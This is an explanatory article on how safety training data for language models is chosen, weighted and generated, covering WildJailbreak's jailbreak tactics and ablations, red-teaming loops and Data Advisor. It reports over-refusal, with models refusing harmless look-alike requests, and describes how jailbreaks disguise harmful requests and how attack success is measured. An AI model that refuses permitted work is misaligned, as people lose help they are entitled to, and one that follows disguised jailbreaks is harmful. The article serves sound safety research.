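# Adaptive selection and weighting of safety training data for language models

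## How safety training data is chosen, and what it means to adapt it

Safety training teaches a language model how to handle harmful, borderline or ethically difficult requests. Safety data consists of example requests, usually paired with a response worth imitating. The simplest approach is to collect all the data before training, but then developers have to choose it before they know where the trained model will fail. In adaptive curation, developers take measurements while they build the data or train the model, and use the results to decide which examples to write, which to keep and how much weight to give each one.

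Adapting safety training data is attractive because safety examples cost money and many of them teach a model to do what it already does. A developer who keeps finding failures and training them away should end up with a model that handles those failures. It is harder to know whether the model will also behave safely in situations that differ from its training data (safety generalisation), and a good score on familiar tests can't show this.

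### How a chat model is made

Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a good example because its developers released the data for every stage of training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), during which the model learns to predict the next token. This produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. If the text is a question about breaking into a house, the model may well answer it.

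In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce example responses. The seven-billion-parameter Think version, which reasons in writing before it answers, is trained on about 2.27 million of them. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) follows, using 200,000 prompts that each have a better and a worse response. It raises the probability of the better response relative to the worse one. In the last stage, reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own responses, a program or a second model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

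Safety data supplies only about 4% of the SFT prompts (89,642) and 6% of the preference prompts (11,881). The RL prompts cover mathematics, coding, instruction following and general chat, with no safety category. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, tested the released model from each stage on SORRY-Bench, a set of harmful requests, and most of the improvement came with SFT. The base model gave unsafe answers to 39.0% of the requests, and the Think model to 8.9% after SFT. The Think model's rate rose after DPO, then fell to 7.6% after RL. A sister version that answers without written reasoning went from 3.0% after SFT to 3.9% after the final stage.

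Other developers use safety data at other stages of training. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) puts it before SFT, and *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes an RL stage that runs on harmful prompts. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) studies the effect of pretraining text that discusses AI systems.

A safety example might contain the request "How can I read my ex-wife's email without her noticing?" A good response declines, explains that this is unlawful access to someone else's account, and perhaps offers help with any underlying dispute. Its benign counterpart, a harmless request written to resemble the harmful one, might be "How can I get back into my own email after losing my phone?" A good response to that gives the recovery procedure. A model trained only on the first kind of example may learn to refuse anything about getting into an email account. Researchers call it over-refusal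 when a model refuses or hedges on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

*How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), a study of multilingual safety training, mixes in ordinary instructions because its safety data would otherwise pair short task requests almost only with refusals. Even for a harmful request, a flat refusal is rarely the best training example. In *MART*, Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2023) score each response separately for safety and helpfulness. They left a curt refusal to write an insulting tweet out of the training set because it scored 0.91 for safety but 0.27 for helpfulness. They kept a reply to a question about dodging taxes, which scored 0.91 and 0.85, that said doing so is illegal and described legal ways to pay less.

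### The weighted loss and its three levers

Fine-tuning adjusts the model's parameters, written θ, to make a quantity called the loss as small as possible. For N examples, the loss is a weighted sum:

$$L(\theta)=\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,\ell_i(\theta)$$

In SFT, ℓᵢ is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the response in example i. It is near zero when that probability is close to one and large when the probability is low. The weight wᵢ sets how strongly the example affects the parameters, and in ordinary training all the weights are equal.

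Developers can change this sum in three ways. They can generate new examples, which adds terms. They can select from an existing pool, which sets some weights to one and the rest to zero. Or they can keep every example and raise or lower its weight. Selection and weighting overlap, because showing an example three times has much the same effect as giving it a weight of three, and drawing examples at random with unequal probabilities is equivalent, on average, to weighting them unequally. If the pool has no example about stalking with location trackers, only generation can add one.

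Selection alone can make a large difference. In *DataRx*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama3-8B-Instruct, an already safety-trained model, on seven everyday tasks such as mathematics and translation, adding one safety example for every hundred task examples. They measured the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempted attacks that draw an unsafe response. With no safety examples, ASR averaged 20.24%. Adding random examples from BeaverTails, a public collection, raised it to 59.23%, while adding the same number of chosen examples lowered it to 13.70%.

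Quality control explains part of that gap. DataRx considers only examples in which a refusal answers a harmful request, and a simpler method that applied the same filter and then balanced the examples across categories reached 27.89%. The Aegis collection gave much better results even with random sampling, which achieved 7.50%, and careful selection improved that to 4.31%. Careful selection seems to help most when the pool is bad.

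Zhang and colleagues trained with LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that is common in this field. LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small added matrices, so a weight matrix W becomes W + BA, where B and A are thin. If W is 4,096 by 4,096 and the thin matrices have width 16, LoRA trains about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. This saving matters because adaptive methods may retrain a model many times.

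### What developers measure

A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate (ASR) of zero, so developers also need to know the over-refusal rate. When Zhang and colleagues varied the amount of safety data in one of their tasks, lower ASR generally came with more over-refusal.

Both figures usually depend on an automatic judge, a model that labels or scores responses in place of a human reader. Judges are useful but imperfect. Bloom is a tool that generates many test scenarios to measure how often and how severely one chosen behaviour occurs. In *Bloom*, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) compared its candidate judges with human scores on 40 transcripts, and the best reached a rank correlation of 0.86. Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025 and later handed to the nonprofit Meridian Labs, tests for many kinds of misbehaviour. An "auditor" model simulates varied scenarios,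 and a judge scores the transcripts.

In an adaptive method, the judge's mistakes do more damage than in a one-off test because they affect which training data is chosen next. The Qwen3Guard developers guarded against this by grading their finished model with different judges. The choice of safety measure can even reverse a result. Latif and colleagues found that the Olmo 3 Think model became less safe during DPO, but its score on Ettinger and colleagues' own safety measure improved from 65.8 to 67.7 in the same step.

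An out-of-distribution (OOD) test uses inputs that differ from the training examples in kind, not only in wording. For a model trained on the email request above, a rephrased version barely tests generalisation. A fairer test might make the model an office assistant that comes across a colleague's password while doing another task. Many published evaluations use inputs closer to the training data. For instance, the Qwen3Guard developers trained a model on prompts from WildJailbreak and tested it on WildJailbreak's evaluation set.

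Developers also have to check what the training has undone. Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier abilities or behaviour caused by training on new data, and it can affect safe behaviour too. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning on harmless data weakened the refusals of all three models, and a higher learning rate (larger adjustments per step) weakened them more. LoRA did not prevent this, even though it leaves the original weights unchanged.

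### The loop and the signals that drive it

Adaptive methods differ in what they measure, but they share a cycle. Developers measure the model, choose examples, train on them, and then measure again because training changes where the model is weak. They also have to measure the particular model they are training. Chang, Kuo and colleagues found in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) that even models with the same data and the same safety training are vulnerable to different attacks.

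Looking for gaps in the data set takes the least compute, because it doesn't require running the target model, the one being made safer. In *Data Advisor* (2024), a language model keeps a running summary of the safety topics covered so far and identifies a missing one for the next generated example to cover. But the target model can already handle a topic well even when the data set has few examples of it.

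Developers can choose safety training data based on the failures they observe in a model. They find these failures by red-teaming, which means deliberately searching for inputs that make the model behave badly. Ge and colleagues do this over several rounds, with a second model writing the attacks. Zhang and colleagues tested whether failures deserve priority. They sorted harmful prompts by whether the target model already refused them, then paired every prompt with the same one-sentence refusal, so the two training sets differed only in their prompts. In all three models they tried, training on the prompts the model had failed to refuse led to a lower attack success rate (ASR) than training on the prompts it already refused.

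That result doesn't carry over to RL without a qualification. SFT supplies the right answer, so a prompt on which the model always fails can still teach it something. In the common group-based form of RL, a response earns credit only by beating the average of the other responses to the same prompt:

$$A_i = r_i - \bar r$$

Here rᵢ is the score of response i and r̄ is the group's average. If all the responses get the same score, as when all are unsafe, every Aᵢ is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. The most useful prompts for RL are the ones a model gets wrong some of the time, so the Qwen3Guard developers sampled eight responses per prompt and discarded the prompts whose responses were all safe or all unsafe.

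Some methods use a model's internal quantities, such as its hidden states, the numbers it computes while processing text. DataRx uses them to estimate how far the model's own response to a prompt is from a proper refusal, which gives a graded ranking instead of a judge's pass or fail. This requires access to the model's weights.

Trial training runs give the most direct signal but take the most compute. Ettinger and colleagues trained on a base set of 100,000 examples, then again with up to 100,000 more from a single category. Adding safety data raised the average over nine benchmarks from 39.2 to 40.9, mostly because of a large gain on a chat benchmark, while four of the nine scores fell, including both coding tests. None of the nine measures safety, so the trial showed only how the safety data affected other abilities. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*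 (2026) extends the idea to entire training recipes, with AI agents proposing 1,601 of them. About 63% include some protection against forgetting, either a penalty for drifting from the original model or some ordinary instruction data.

### A small example

Suppose a developer can afford 1,000 new training examples, and tests show that the model fails on 2% of prompts in category A, 10% in category B and 40% in category C. An obvious rule is to give each category k a share in proportion to its failure rate, r:

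$$p_k=\frac{r_k}{\sum_j r_j}$$

The rates add up to 52, so the shares are 2/52, 10/52 and 40/52, or about 4%, 19% and 77%.

| Rule | A (fails 2%) | B (fails 10%) | C (fails 40%) | Training prompts the model now fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 33% | 33% | 33% | 17% |
| Proportional to failure | 4% | 19% | 77% | 33% |
| Proportional, with a 15% minimum | 17% | 26% | 57% | 26% |

The last column shows the gain. With equal shares, the model would currently get only about 173 of the 1,000 prompts wrong. The proportional rule nearly doubles that, to 328. If training on prompts the model gets wrong helps more than training on those it gets right, the proportional rule improves safety more with the same number of prompts.

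The problem is in category A, which drops from 333 examples to 38. All three categories share the same parameters, so training mostly on C can shift the model's behaviour on A, and with only 4% of the data, the A examples do little to counteract that shift. Suppose training lowers the failure rate from 40% to 10% on C and from 10% to 5% on B, and raises it from 2% to 6% on A. The average over the three categories falls from 17% to 7%. But if 90% of the harmful requests real users send belong to A, 8% to B and 2% to C, the failure rate in actual use rises from 3.4% to 6.0%.

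A minimum share is the simplest remedy. The developer reserves a fraction m for each of the K categories and divides only the remainder by failure rate:

$$p_k=m+(1-Km)\,\frac{r_k}{\sum_j r_j}$$

With m at 15%, category A keeps 171 examples and the number of failing prompts is still about 258. (Distributionally robust optimisation is stricter, training against whichever group is doing worst.) A minimum also protects against bad measurement. Two failures in 100 test prompts are compatible with a true rate from about 0.6% to 7%, which is too uncertain to justify stripping a category of its data.

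Some evidence suggests that covering more harm categories helps. In *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025), the attack success rate was 23.40% with 150 safety examples spread across harm categories and 27.39% with 150 random ones. This support is only modest because the random figure had an uncertainty of 3.67 points.

However the training data is divided among categories, the next round of testing has to include the categories that got little of it. Commercial models also perform unevenly across categories. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 reported very low over-refusal in the areas it was discussing but some regressions in conversations about suicide and self-harm. Anthropic handled these largely by adding standing instructions to its chat app and left the rest to be addressed when training later models.

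### Older roots

Adaptive data selection predates chatbots. In active learning, a branch of machine learning that was well established by the 1990s, an algorithm picks the unlabelled examples that a human should label next, often those on which its predictions are least certain. Hard-example mining, a method familiar from computer vision, adds a system's errors to its training set, such as patches of wallpaper that a face detector wrongly classified as faces.

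The closest precedent in language safety is *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (2019), a study from Facebook AI Research. Dinan, Humeau and colleagues built a classifier for offensive messages and asked crowdworkers to submit offensive messages that it would mark as safe. They retrained it on the successful attacks and repeated the cycle, collecting 1,000 attacks in each of three rounds. Workers found the job harder each round, and their average score fell from 4.56 out of 5 in the first to 1.6 in the third.

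The researchers reported F1, which combines the share of offensive messages a classifier catches with the share of its flagged messages that are actually offensive. On the collected attacks, the original classifier scored zero by construction, and the final one scored 67.6. A classifier trained on the same number of offensive messages that people wrote without trying to fool a classifier scored 41.8, so adaptive collection improved performance on these attacks.

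As the example above suggests, it also made the classifier perform worse on the original test of Wikipedia comments, where F1 fell from 83.3 to 78.0. The classifier caught slightly more of the offensive comments than before, but the share of flagged comments that were actually offensive fell from 85% to 71%. Wrongly flagging inoffensive comments is a classifier's equivalent of over-refusal.

Dinan and colleagues then let workers place their message inside a conversation, where a remark can be hurtful because of what came before it. For example, one speaker mentions a love of reading, and the other replies that menus don't count. Against the classifier that had already gone through three rounds of attacks, the workers' average score rose again, from 1.6 to 2.89.

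## Which kinds of example a safety data set needs: WildJailbreak

Adaptive methods change which examples a model sees, so it helps to know what each kind of example does in a fixed data set. The most detailed evidence comes from WildJailbreak, a public collection of about 262,000 examples. Jiang, Rao and colleagues (*WildTeaming at Scale*, 2024) built it to help models resist jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request so that a model will answer it. They also trained models with some kinds of example left out.

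WildJailbreak is still in use. Chang and colleagues included it in the standard safety data for their 150 models. *ReSI* (2026), which automates the search for a training recipe, uses it as both a source of safety examples and a test.

### Building the four types

Older public safety data contained few realistic jailbreaks. Jiang and colleagues counted about two jailbreak tactics per prompt in three of these data sets, compared with about six in the attacks that real users write.

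To gather those attacks, they searched two public logs of chatbot conversations. They kept about 16,850 prompts that came from conversations flagged by a moderation tool and also drew a harmful response from a lightly safety-trained model. They read about 200 of these by hand and identified 35 tactics, such as hiding the harm in humour. GPT-4 then separated the underlying request from its disguise in every prompt and labelled both known and new tactics. Merging near-duplicates reduced about 105,000 labels to 5,688 distinct tactics.

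A language model creates each new attack by rewriting a plain harmful request with two to seven randomly chosen tactics. Two classifiers discard rewrites that are off topic or no longer harmful. The choice of tactics doesn't depend on which ones work on the target model, so this isn't adaptive curation.

The same procedure, applied to harmless requests, produces prompts that look like jailbreaks but ask for nothing harmful. That gives four types:

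| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 50,050 prompts, such as a request for a list of undercover agents | 50,050 prompts, such as a question about avoiding bacteria in raw sushi |
| Adversarial | 82,728 prompts, such as a request for a patient's therapy notes, presented as memory research | 78,706 prompts, such as a question about bias against left-handed people, wrapped in code words and imaginary rules |

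GPT-3.5 wrote the responses, which are detailed refusals for the harmful prompts and ordinary answers for the harmless ones.

### What each type contributes

Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, a base model, on 300,000 general examples from which they had removed every refusal they could find. They added 200,000 examples from WildJailbreak, 50,000 of each type, and then repeated the training with only some of the types.

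In the table below, HarmBench contains plain harmful requests, and DAN ("Do Anything Now") contains jailbreak templates written by people. XSTest includes harmless questions, such as how to kill weeds, that contain alarming words. AlpacaEval measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers to those of a reference model. All figures are percentages.

| Safety data | HarmBench ASR | DAN ASR | WildJailbreak ASR | XSTest over-refusal | WildJailbreak over-refusal | AlpacaEval wins |
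|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1 | 66.0 | 71.0 | 8.4 | 0.8 | 75.9 |
| All four types | 3.1 | 14.0 | 1.7 | 8.8 | 1.6 | 74.6 |
| Harmful only | 5.7 | 36.7 | 0.2 | 10.0 | 54.4 | 73.9 |
| Plain only | 1.9 | 43.7 | 57.5 | 6.4 | 1.2 | 72.4 |
| Plain harmful only | 5.0 | 49.3 | 58.2 | 10.4 | 2.0 | 74.5 |
| Adversarial only | 20.8 | 16.0 | 2.5 | 6.8 | 2.8 | 72.6 |
| Adversarial harmful only | 32.1 | 44.3 | 1.0 | 7.2 | 54.8 | 73.5 |

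The model trained only on harmful examples resisted WildJailbreak's attacks best, but it refused more than half of the harmless prompts that resembled them. The model trained on all four types of example refused 1.6% of those prompts, and its attack success rate was only 1.5 points higher.

A model that had seen jailbreak-style prompts only when they were harmful also refused harmless prompts in that style, but it answered XSTest's ordinary harmless questions as readily as a model trained without safety data. Leaving out plain harmless examples had a smaller effect. It raised the plain-data model's over-refusal on XSTest from 6.4% to 10.4%, or ten more prompts out of 250.

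A safety data set needs both plain and adversarial examples. Training on plain examples alone nearly eliminated failures on HarmBench, but WildJailbreak's attacks still succeeded 57.5% of the time. Training on adversarial examples carried over better to plain requests than the reverse, but still left an attack success rate of 20.8%.

The harmless examples also seem to have made the models safer. When Jiang and colleagues added harmless adversarial examples to the harmful adversarial ones, ASR on DAN fell from 44.3% to 16.0%, even though the added examples teach the model to comply. One plausible reason is that the jailbreak style no longer predicts whether the model should refuse, so the model has to rely on something closer to harmful intent.

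General ability barely changed. With the full mixture, the AlpacaEval score fell by 1.3 points, while the score on MT-Bench, which rates longer conversations out of ten, rose from 5.84 to 6.29.

The ASR of 1.7% is for test prompts made in the same way as the training prompts, so the 14.0% on DAN is a better guide to unfamiliar attacks. Another model had a higher ASR on DAN, 27.3%, even though its safety data included DAN prompts, along with two older public collections. With that older mixture, ASR on HarmBench was 66.0%, higher than with no safety data. Jiang and colleagues suspect the reason is that the older collections pair a better response with a worse one, and the better one may still be a poor response to imitate.

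Small differences in the table deserve some caution, since each row describes one model. Chang and colleagues measured how often their models failed to refuse jailbreaks, and attributed 49% of the variation to the pretraining data, 32% to the particular pretraining run and 19% to the order of the later training examples. Such variation is very unlikely to produce a gap between 1.6% and 54.4%, but it could easily produce one between 1.9% and 3.1%.

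### How many examples are enough

Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) had already shown in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* that a small amount of safety data can make a model safer. They mixed between 100 and 2,000 safety examples into 20,000 ordinary instructions and fine-tuned LLaMA 7B and two other models with LoRA. Harmfulness began to fall with the first 100 examples, and 500 to 1,000 reduced it substantially without hurting general ability.

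Over-refusal grew with the amount of safety data. With 2,000 safety examples, about 9% of the mixture, the model refused more than half of 50 harmless questions from an early version of XSTest. Bianchi and colleagues suspect that their training data had too few examples like those questions.

Refusals carried over only partly between requests phrased as questions and requests phrased as instructions. Models trained on questions ("How do I break into a house?") complied more often with harmful instructions ("Write a step-by-step guide to breaking into a house") than models trained on instructions did.

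Jiang and colleagues needed far more data than Bianchi and colleagues. Their combined score averages how often a model resists harmful prompts and how often it answers harmless ones. Adding 2,000 WildJailbreak examples to 150,000 general ones improved safety considerably, but raising the score above 95% took up to 60,000. The two studies are compatible because Bianchi and colleagues tested direct requests, not jailbreaks. A few hundred examples can teach a model to refuse openly harmful requests, but it takes many more to teach it to recognise disguised ones without also refusing harmless prompts that resemble them.

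Returns also diminish quickly in most newer experiments. In *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026), the unsafe rate of a Llama 3.1 model fell from 2.75% with 600 safety examples to 1.00% with 1,000, and only to 0.70% with 1,800. Over-refusal stayed between 11.4% and 13.0%, so more safety data doesn't always increase it. *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) reports that 25% to 50% of the available attack examples usually worked about as well as all of them.

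For reasoning models, the quality of the examples can matter more than a large difference in quantity. Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *STAR-1*, began with about 41,000 harmful requests and wrote a safety policy for each category of harm. They had DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, reason through each request under the relevant policy before responding. They kept the 2,368 results to which GPT-4o gave full marks, then removed examples from the most common categories and sources until 1,000 remained.

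They fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter model that had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1. Its average safety rate on four tests rose from 45.4% to 93.3%, while its average on five reasoning tests fell from 60.4% to 57.4%. Training the same model on SafeChain, an earlier collection of 40,000 examples, raised its safety rate to only 70.6%, and training it on a random 1,000 of those examples raised it to 67.1%. With 1,000 lower-scoring STAR-1 examples, the model reached 83.9%, so both the policy-based reasoning and the strict filter appear to help. The length of the reasoning may not matter much, since *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found short or templated reasoning about as effective.

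STAR-1 contains no harmless requests and, predictably, two models trained on it avoided over-refusal on only 68.9% of XSTest's borderline questions. Adding 915 benign counterparts raised this to 78.1% but lowered the safety rate from 94.0% to 90.3%.

### Refusal style and benign counterparts

The wording of the refusals matters too. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, split the response in each of 256 examples from Bianchi and colleagues' data into a stock refusal sentence and the reasons that followed it. They then trained base models on different parts, mixed with 1,024 general examples.

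Llama-3.1-8B answered 39% of XSTest's harmless questions after training on both the stock sentence and the reasons, and 71% after training on the reasons alone. Dropping the stock sentence had little effect on safety. Compliance stayed at 2% on one set of harmful requests and rose from 2% to 6% on another, while the average over four jailbreak tests barely changed. When the reasons named the specific act, such as counterfeiting money, the model answered 80% of the harmless questions.

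The stock sentence appears to make the model react to alarming words. In one experiment, Kim and Kim added it only to training responses for prompts containing a chosen keyword. With "shoot" as the keyword, the share of harmless "shoot" questions that the model answered fell from 88% to 72%, and the share also fell for each of the four other keywords they tried. Repetition probably contributes, because even a fixed "Thank you for asking!" before the reasons cut the share of XSTest questions answered from 71% to 44%. *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (2026) similarly attributes false refusals to training data that pairs varied prompts with near-identical responses.

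This may explain a surprising difference between older results. Jiang and colleagues' model was trained on only harmful examples of plain requests, yet it refused just 10.4% of XSTest's harmless questions, while Bianchi and colleagues' model refused over half after training on far less data. WildJailbreak's more detailed refusals could be one reason, although the two studies also used different general data and judges.

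Benign counterparts work best when they closely match the harmful examples. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) defines the boundary of refusal with pairs of prompts that share a topic and differ only in intent. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026), harmless examples that were less similar to the harmful ones led to noticeably more refusals, but also to a lower attack success rate. *How I Aligned Your Model* creates very close pairs by replacing the harmful words in a prompt with harmless ones. Human raters agreed with only 65% of its harmless labels, compared with 91% of its harmful ones, often because a softened prompt still sounded harmful. Some of the refusals counted as over-refusal on such pairs may therefore be reasonable caution.

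Besides the pairs, the amount of general data matters. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes a small Brazilian Portuguese model whose developers increased their harmful seed prompts from 50 to 465 without adding general data. The general share of the mixture fell from about 49% to 10.6%, and over-refusal nearly doubled. Restoring the general share fixed most of this, but the model still refused some people who wanted to help a friend in crisis until the developers added more examples of such requests. The tests were small, with 34 prompts for over-refusal. In *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025), more general data protected general ability but reduced the gain in safety.

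### Models that already refuse

Most of these experiments start from base models that have not yet learned to refuse, and Jiang and colleagues also removed refusals from their general data. A finished chat model already handles most direct requests, so someone improving it faces a different problem.

Wang and colleagues also trained ordinary safety-trained models on STAR-1. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct began with safety rates of 99.0% and 96.0% on two tests of direct requests, but 73.2% on WildJailbreak. Nearly all the room for improvement was in less direct prompts, so another thousand plain harmful examples would probably have taught it little. Training on STAR-1 raised its WildJailbreak score to 87.2% when the responses included written reasoning and to 99.6% when they didn't. For the reasoning models, removing the reasoning made the data less effective, so the best style of response depends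 on the model's earlier training.

Diao, Mou and colleagues (2025), in *AutoRed*, tested how far such an improvement extends. AutoRed writes attacks from the viewpoint of invented people, such as pharmacists or engineers, so that a harmful request resembles a professional question. Diao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 2,000 of these prompts paired with refusals, plus 7,000 general examples.

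| Test | ASR before | ASR after |
|---|---|---|
| AutoRed's hardest prompts (in-domain) | 70.37% | 0.37% |
| ReNeLLM, which hides requests inside other tasks | 44.55% | 19.35% |
| CodeChameleon, which disguises requests as code problems | 2.56% | 3.66% |
| BeaverTails, written by people | 1.57% | 0.14% |

Training removed almost all the failures on the familiar kind of attack and a little over half of those on ReNeLLM, so the improvement generalised, though much less than the in-domain figure suggests. The MT-Bench score fell only from 7.2 to 7.0, but MT-Bench doesn't test whether the model now refuses genuine pharmacists. The WildJailbreak ablation gives good reason to worry that it does, and the comparison includes no over-refusal test.

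More varied data doesn't reliably close the gap. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) tested this on guard models, which flag bad behaviour in other models' output. Training on more kinds of failure consistently improved detection of scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own aims, but barely changed or even worsened detection of some other failures. The effect of diversity can also depend on model size. In *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025), which concerns ordinary fine-tuning data, low diversity increased the risk of harmful output from a small Llama model, while high diversity increased it for a 70-billion-parameter one.

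Results about response style have better support at scale. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) compares refusal training with training that aims for the most helpful response that is still safe. One pair of models, similar to o4-mini, was designed to differ only in this respect. The other pair, the released models o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, differ in many ways. The overall patterns were similar in both pairs.

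The effects of a good SFT mixture can fade during later training, as the Olmo 3 results showed. For the version without written reasoning, Latif and colleagues found that the share of unsafe answers on AILuminate, another set of harmful requests, rose from 4.8% after SFT to 9.8% at the end of training, a larger rise than on SORRY-Bench.

Recent open models still differ widely in how they balance refusing harmful requests against answering benign ones. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B almost never complied with harmful requests, but it refused 31.8% of the benign counterparts derived from HarmBench. Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct refused only 4.6% of these benign requests. It complied with none of the 200 original English attacks, but with 13.7% when the attacks were in other languages.

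## Generating examples for topics the data set lacks: Data Advisor

WildJailbreak's four types describe the form of a request, but safety data also has to cover enough harmful topics, which are hard to list fully in advance. *Data Advisor*, a 2024 method from researchers at the University of Southern California and Amazon, uses a language model to look for missing topics while the data is generated.

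### From Self-Instruct to a running summary

Data Advisor builds on a common way to generate training data. In *Self-Instruct*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) started with 175 handwritten tasks. At each step they showed GPT-3 eight tasks, six handwritten and two it had generated earlier, and had it write new ones. They added a new task to the pool only if its wording differed enough from that of every existing task, and ended up with about 52,000 instructions.

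The filter removes near-copies, but it can't steer the generator towards particular topics. If none of the eight examples involves insurance fraud, nothing prompts the generator to write about it. The generator's output also goes back into the pool, so any bias towards certain topics can grow.

Data Advisor adds two steps before each round of generation, in which a language model, the advisor, updates a running summary of the data and then identifies a missing category of harm. The update requires only the previous summary and the newest example's category, so the advisor never has to reread the whole data set. In the researchers' example, the seed data covers self-harm, violence and illegal activities, and the newest prompt concerns a privacy violation. The advisor adds privacy violation to the summary. Then, given the summary and a question about which category is missing, it outputs cyberbullying.

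A generator model takes that topic and a few existing examples and writes a prompt about spreading rumours about someone online. A separate safety-trained model writes a safe response, and the pair goes into the data set. The summary then includes cyberbullying, so the next round should target a different topic.

The summary lists short topic names without counts, so a topic with one weak example looks the same as one with five hundred. The researchers say the method finds underrepresented topics as well as missing ones, but the list shows only whether a topic is present.

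### What the experiment found

The researchers used Mistral-7B-Instruct to generate 10,000 prompts with each method and Llama2-Chat-7B to write the responses. Data Advisor produced ten prompts per round, so 10,000 prompts would take about 1,000 rounds. The researchers mixed the safety data with 9,000 ordinary instruction examples and used LoRA to fine-tune the seven-billion-parameter base versions of Mistral, Llama 2 and Falcon.

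The researchers tested the models on 550 harmful questions from CatQA and 700 from BeaverTails. The safety score is the percentage of responses that LlamaGuard, a safety classifier, labelled safe.

| | CatQA | BeaverTails |
|---|---|---|
| Base models' safety scores | 26.4 to 47.3 | 50.7 to 57.0 |
| Average gain with Self-Instruct | 41.5 points | 26.7 points |
| Average gain with Data Advisor | 51.6 points | 31.3 points |

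Self-Instruct data provided most of the improvement, and Data Advisor added another 10.1 points on CatQA and 4.6 on BeaverTails. Models trained on Data Advisor's data also scored 1.6 points higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. The largest difference on CatQA was in economic harm, at 24 points, or 12 of the category's 50 questions. Both safety tests cover well-known kinds of harm, so they don't measure whether the more unusual topics in the data were useful.

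The experiment also can't show how much the running summary contributed, because the researchers didn't compare Data Advisor with a simpler method that draws topics from a fixed list of harms.

The ordinary instructions were essential for preserving Mistral's MMLU score. When Mistral was trained on the safety data alone, its safety scores exceeded 99%, but its MMLU score dropped by 16.9% and fell below the base model's. Training on both gave a better MMLU score than training on the instructions alone.

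The researchers measured diversity by the percentage of eight-word sequences in the prompts that were distinct. Data Advisor scored 91.8%, higher than the human-curated CatQA, while Self-Instruct never exceeded 42%. Self-Instruct evidently repeats itself a lot, but varied wording doesn't guarantee varied topics. Data Advisor also instructs its generator to avoid words from the examples, which directly raises its score. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Less is Enough* that standard measures of varied wording correlated only weakly with how much the data improved a model.

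### New topics and new names

The researchers also checked the loop's intermediate output and found that 84% of the summaries were correct, meaning that they included the new topic and dropped nothing, and that 75% of the proposed weaknesses were new safety issues. Between the first and last 500 rounds, the share of correct summaries fell from 85% to 83%, and the share of new issues fell from 77% to 71%. Repeated issues do limited damage because a round spent on an old topic still adds prompts about it.

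The 75% figure is probably too high, because the researchers judged novelty by comparing key words. Some of the advisor's topics have new names but overlap with familiar harms. In round 357 it proposed "Virtual Identity Attack", which led to a prompt about hacking someone's social media account. "Social Isolation" (round 528) and "Existential Crisis" (round 663) both led to prompts about causing emotional distress.

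"Conceptual Discombobulation", from round 453, looks more like novelty for its own sake. The resulting prompt is a request for ways to challenge the foundations of a philosophical belief and make the people who hold it confused and uncomfortable. Apart from the intended discomfort, this is ordinary philosophy teaching. "Moral Dilemma Inducing", from round 997, is similarly close to an exercise for an ethics class.

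The advisor's instructions encourage such suggestions. It has to avoid words already on the list and explore harm creatively, and it has no option to answer that nothing important is missing. Some late topics are still useful. "Threat to Linguistic Diversity", from round 725, led to a prompt about eradicating a minority language, which governments have attempted. But the order in which topics appear has little to do with their severity. "Biological Harm", about deliberately spreading disease, appeared in round 226, long after "Spatiotemporal Manipulation" in round 28.

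A strange category wastes ten prompts, and if the paired responses are refusals, the model may also learn to refuse ordinary requests for a strong argument against someone's beliefs.

### Gaps in the data and gaps in the model

Data Advisor's main limitation is that it adapts to gaps in the data but not to the target model. The researchers chose this design so that one data set could serve many models. They therefore gave all three models the same examples, although the models' initial safety scores on CatQA differed by about 20 points.

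Data Advisor looks for topics on which the data set has few or no good examples, and these may differ from the topics on which the model responds badly. A model trained on no examples about disease may still refuse to help spread it, because it has learned to refuse other dangerous requests. The same model may have been trained on hundreds of examples about fraud and still help with fraud when the request is disguised as a scene in a play. Data Advisor would generate more prompts about disease and treat fraud as covered.

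The evaluation would not have revealed the second problem because it included only direct questions, not jailbreaks. Data Advisor's prompts are mostly plain, and WildJailbreak's plain examples did little to protect a model against disguised requests.

The researchers also didn't measure over-refusal, which MMLU doesn't test. There are two reasons to expect some. The generator's instructions call only for harmful requests, so the data has no deliberate benign counterparts. The responses also came from a Llama 2 chat model, and *XSTest* (2023) reports that one configuration of Llama 2 generally exaggerated safety and wouldn't even explain how to blow up a balloon. Training on responses from such a model could cause over-refusal too.

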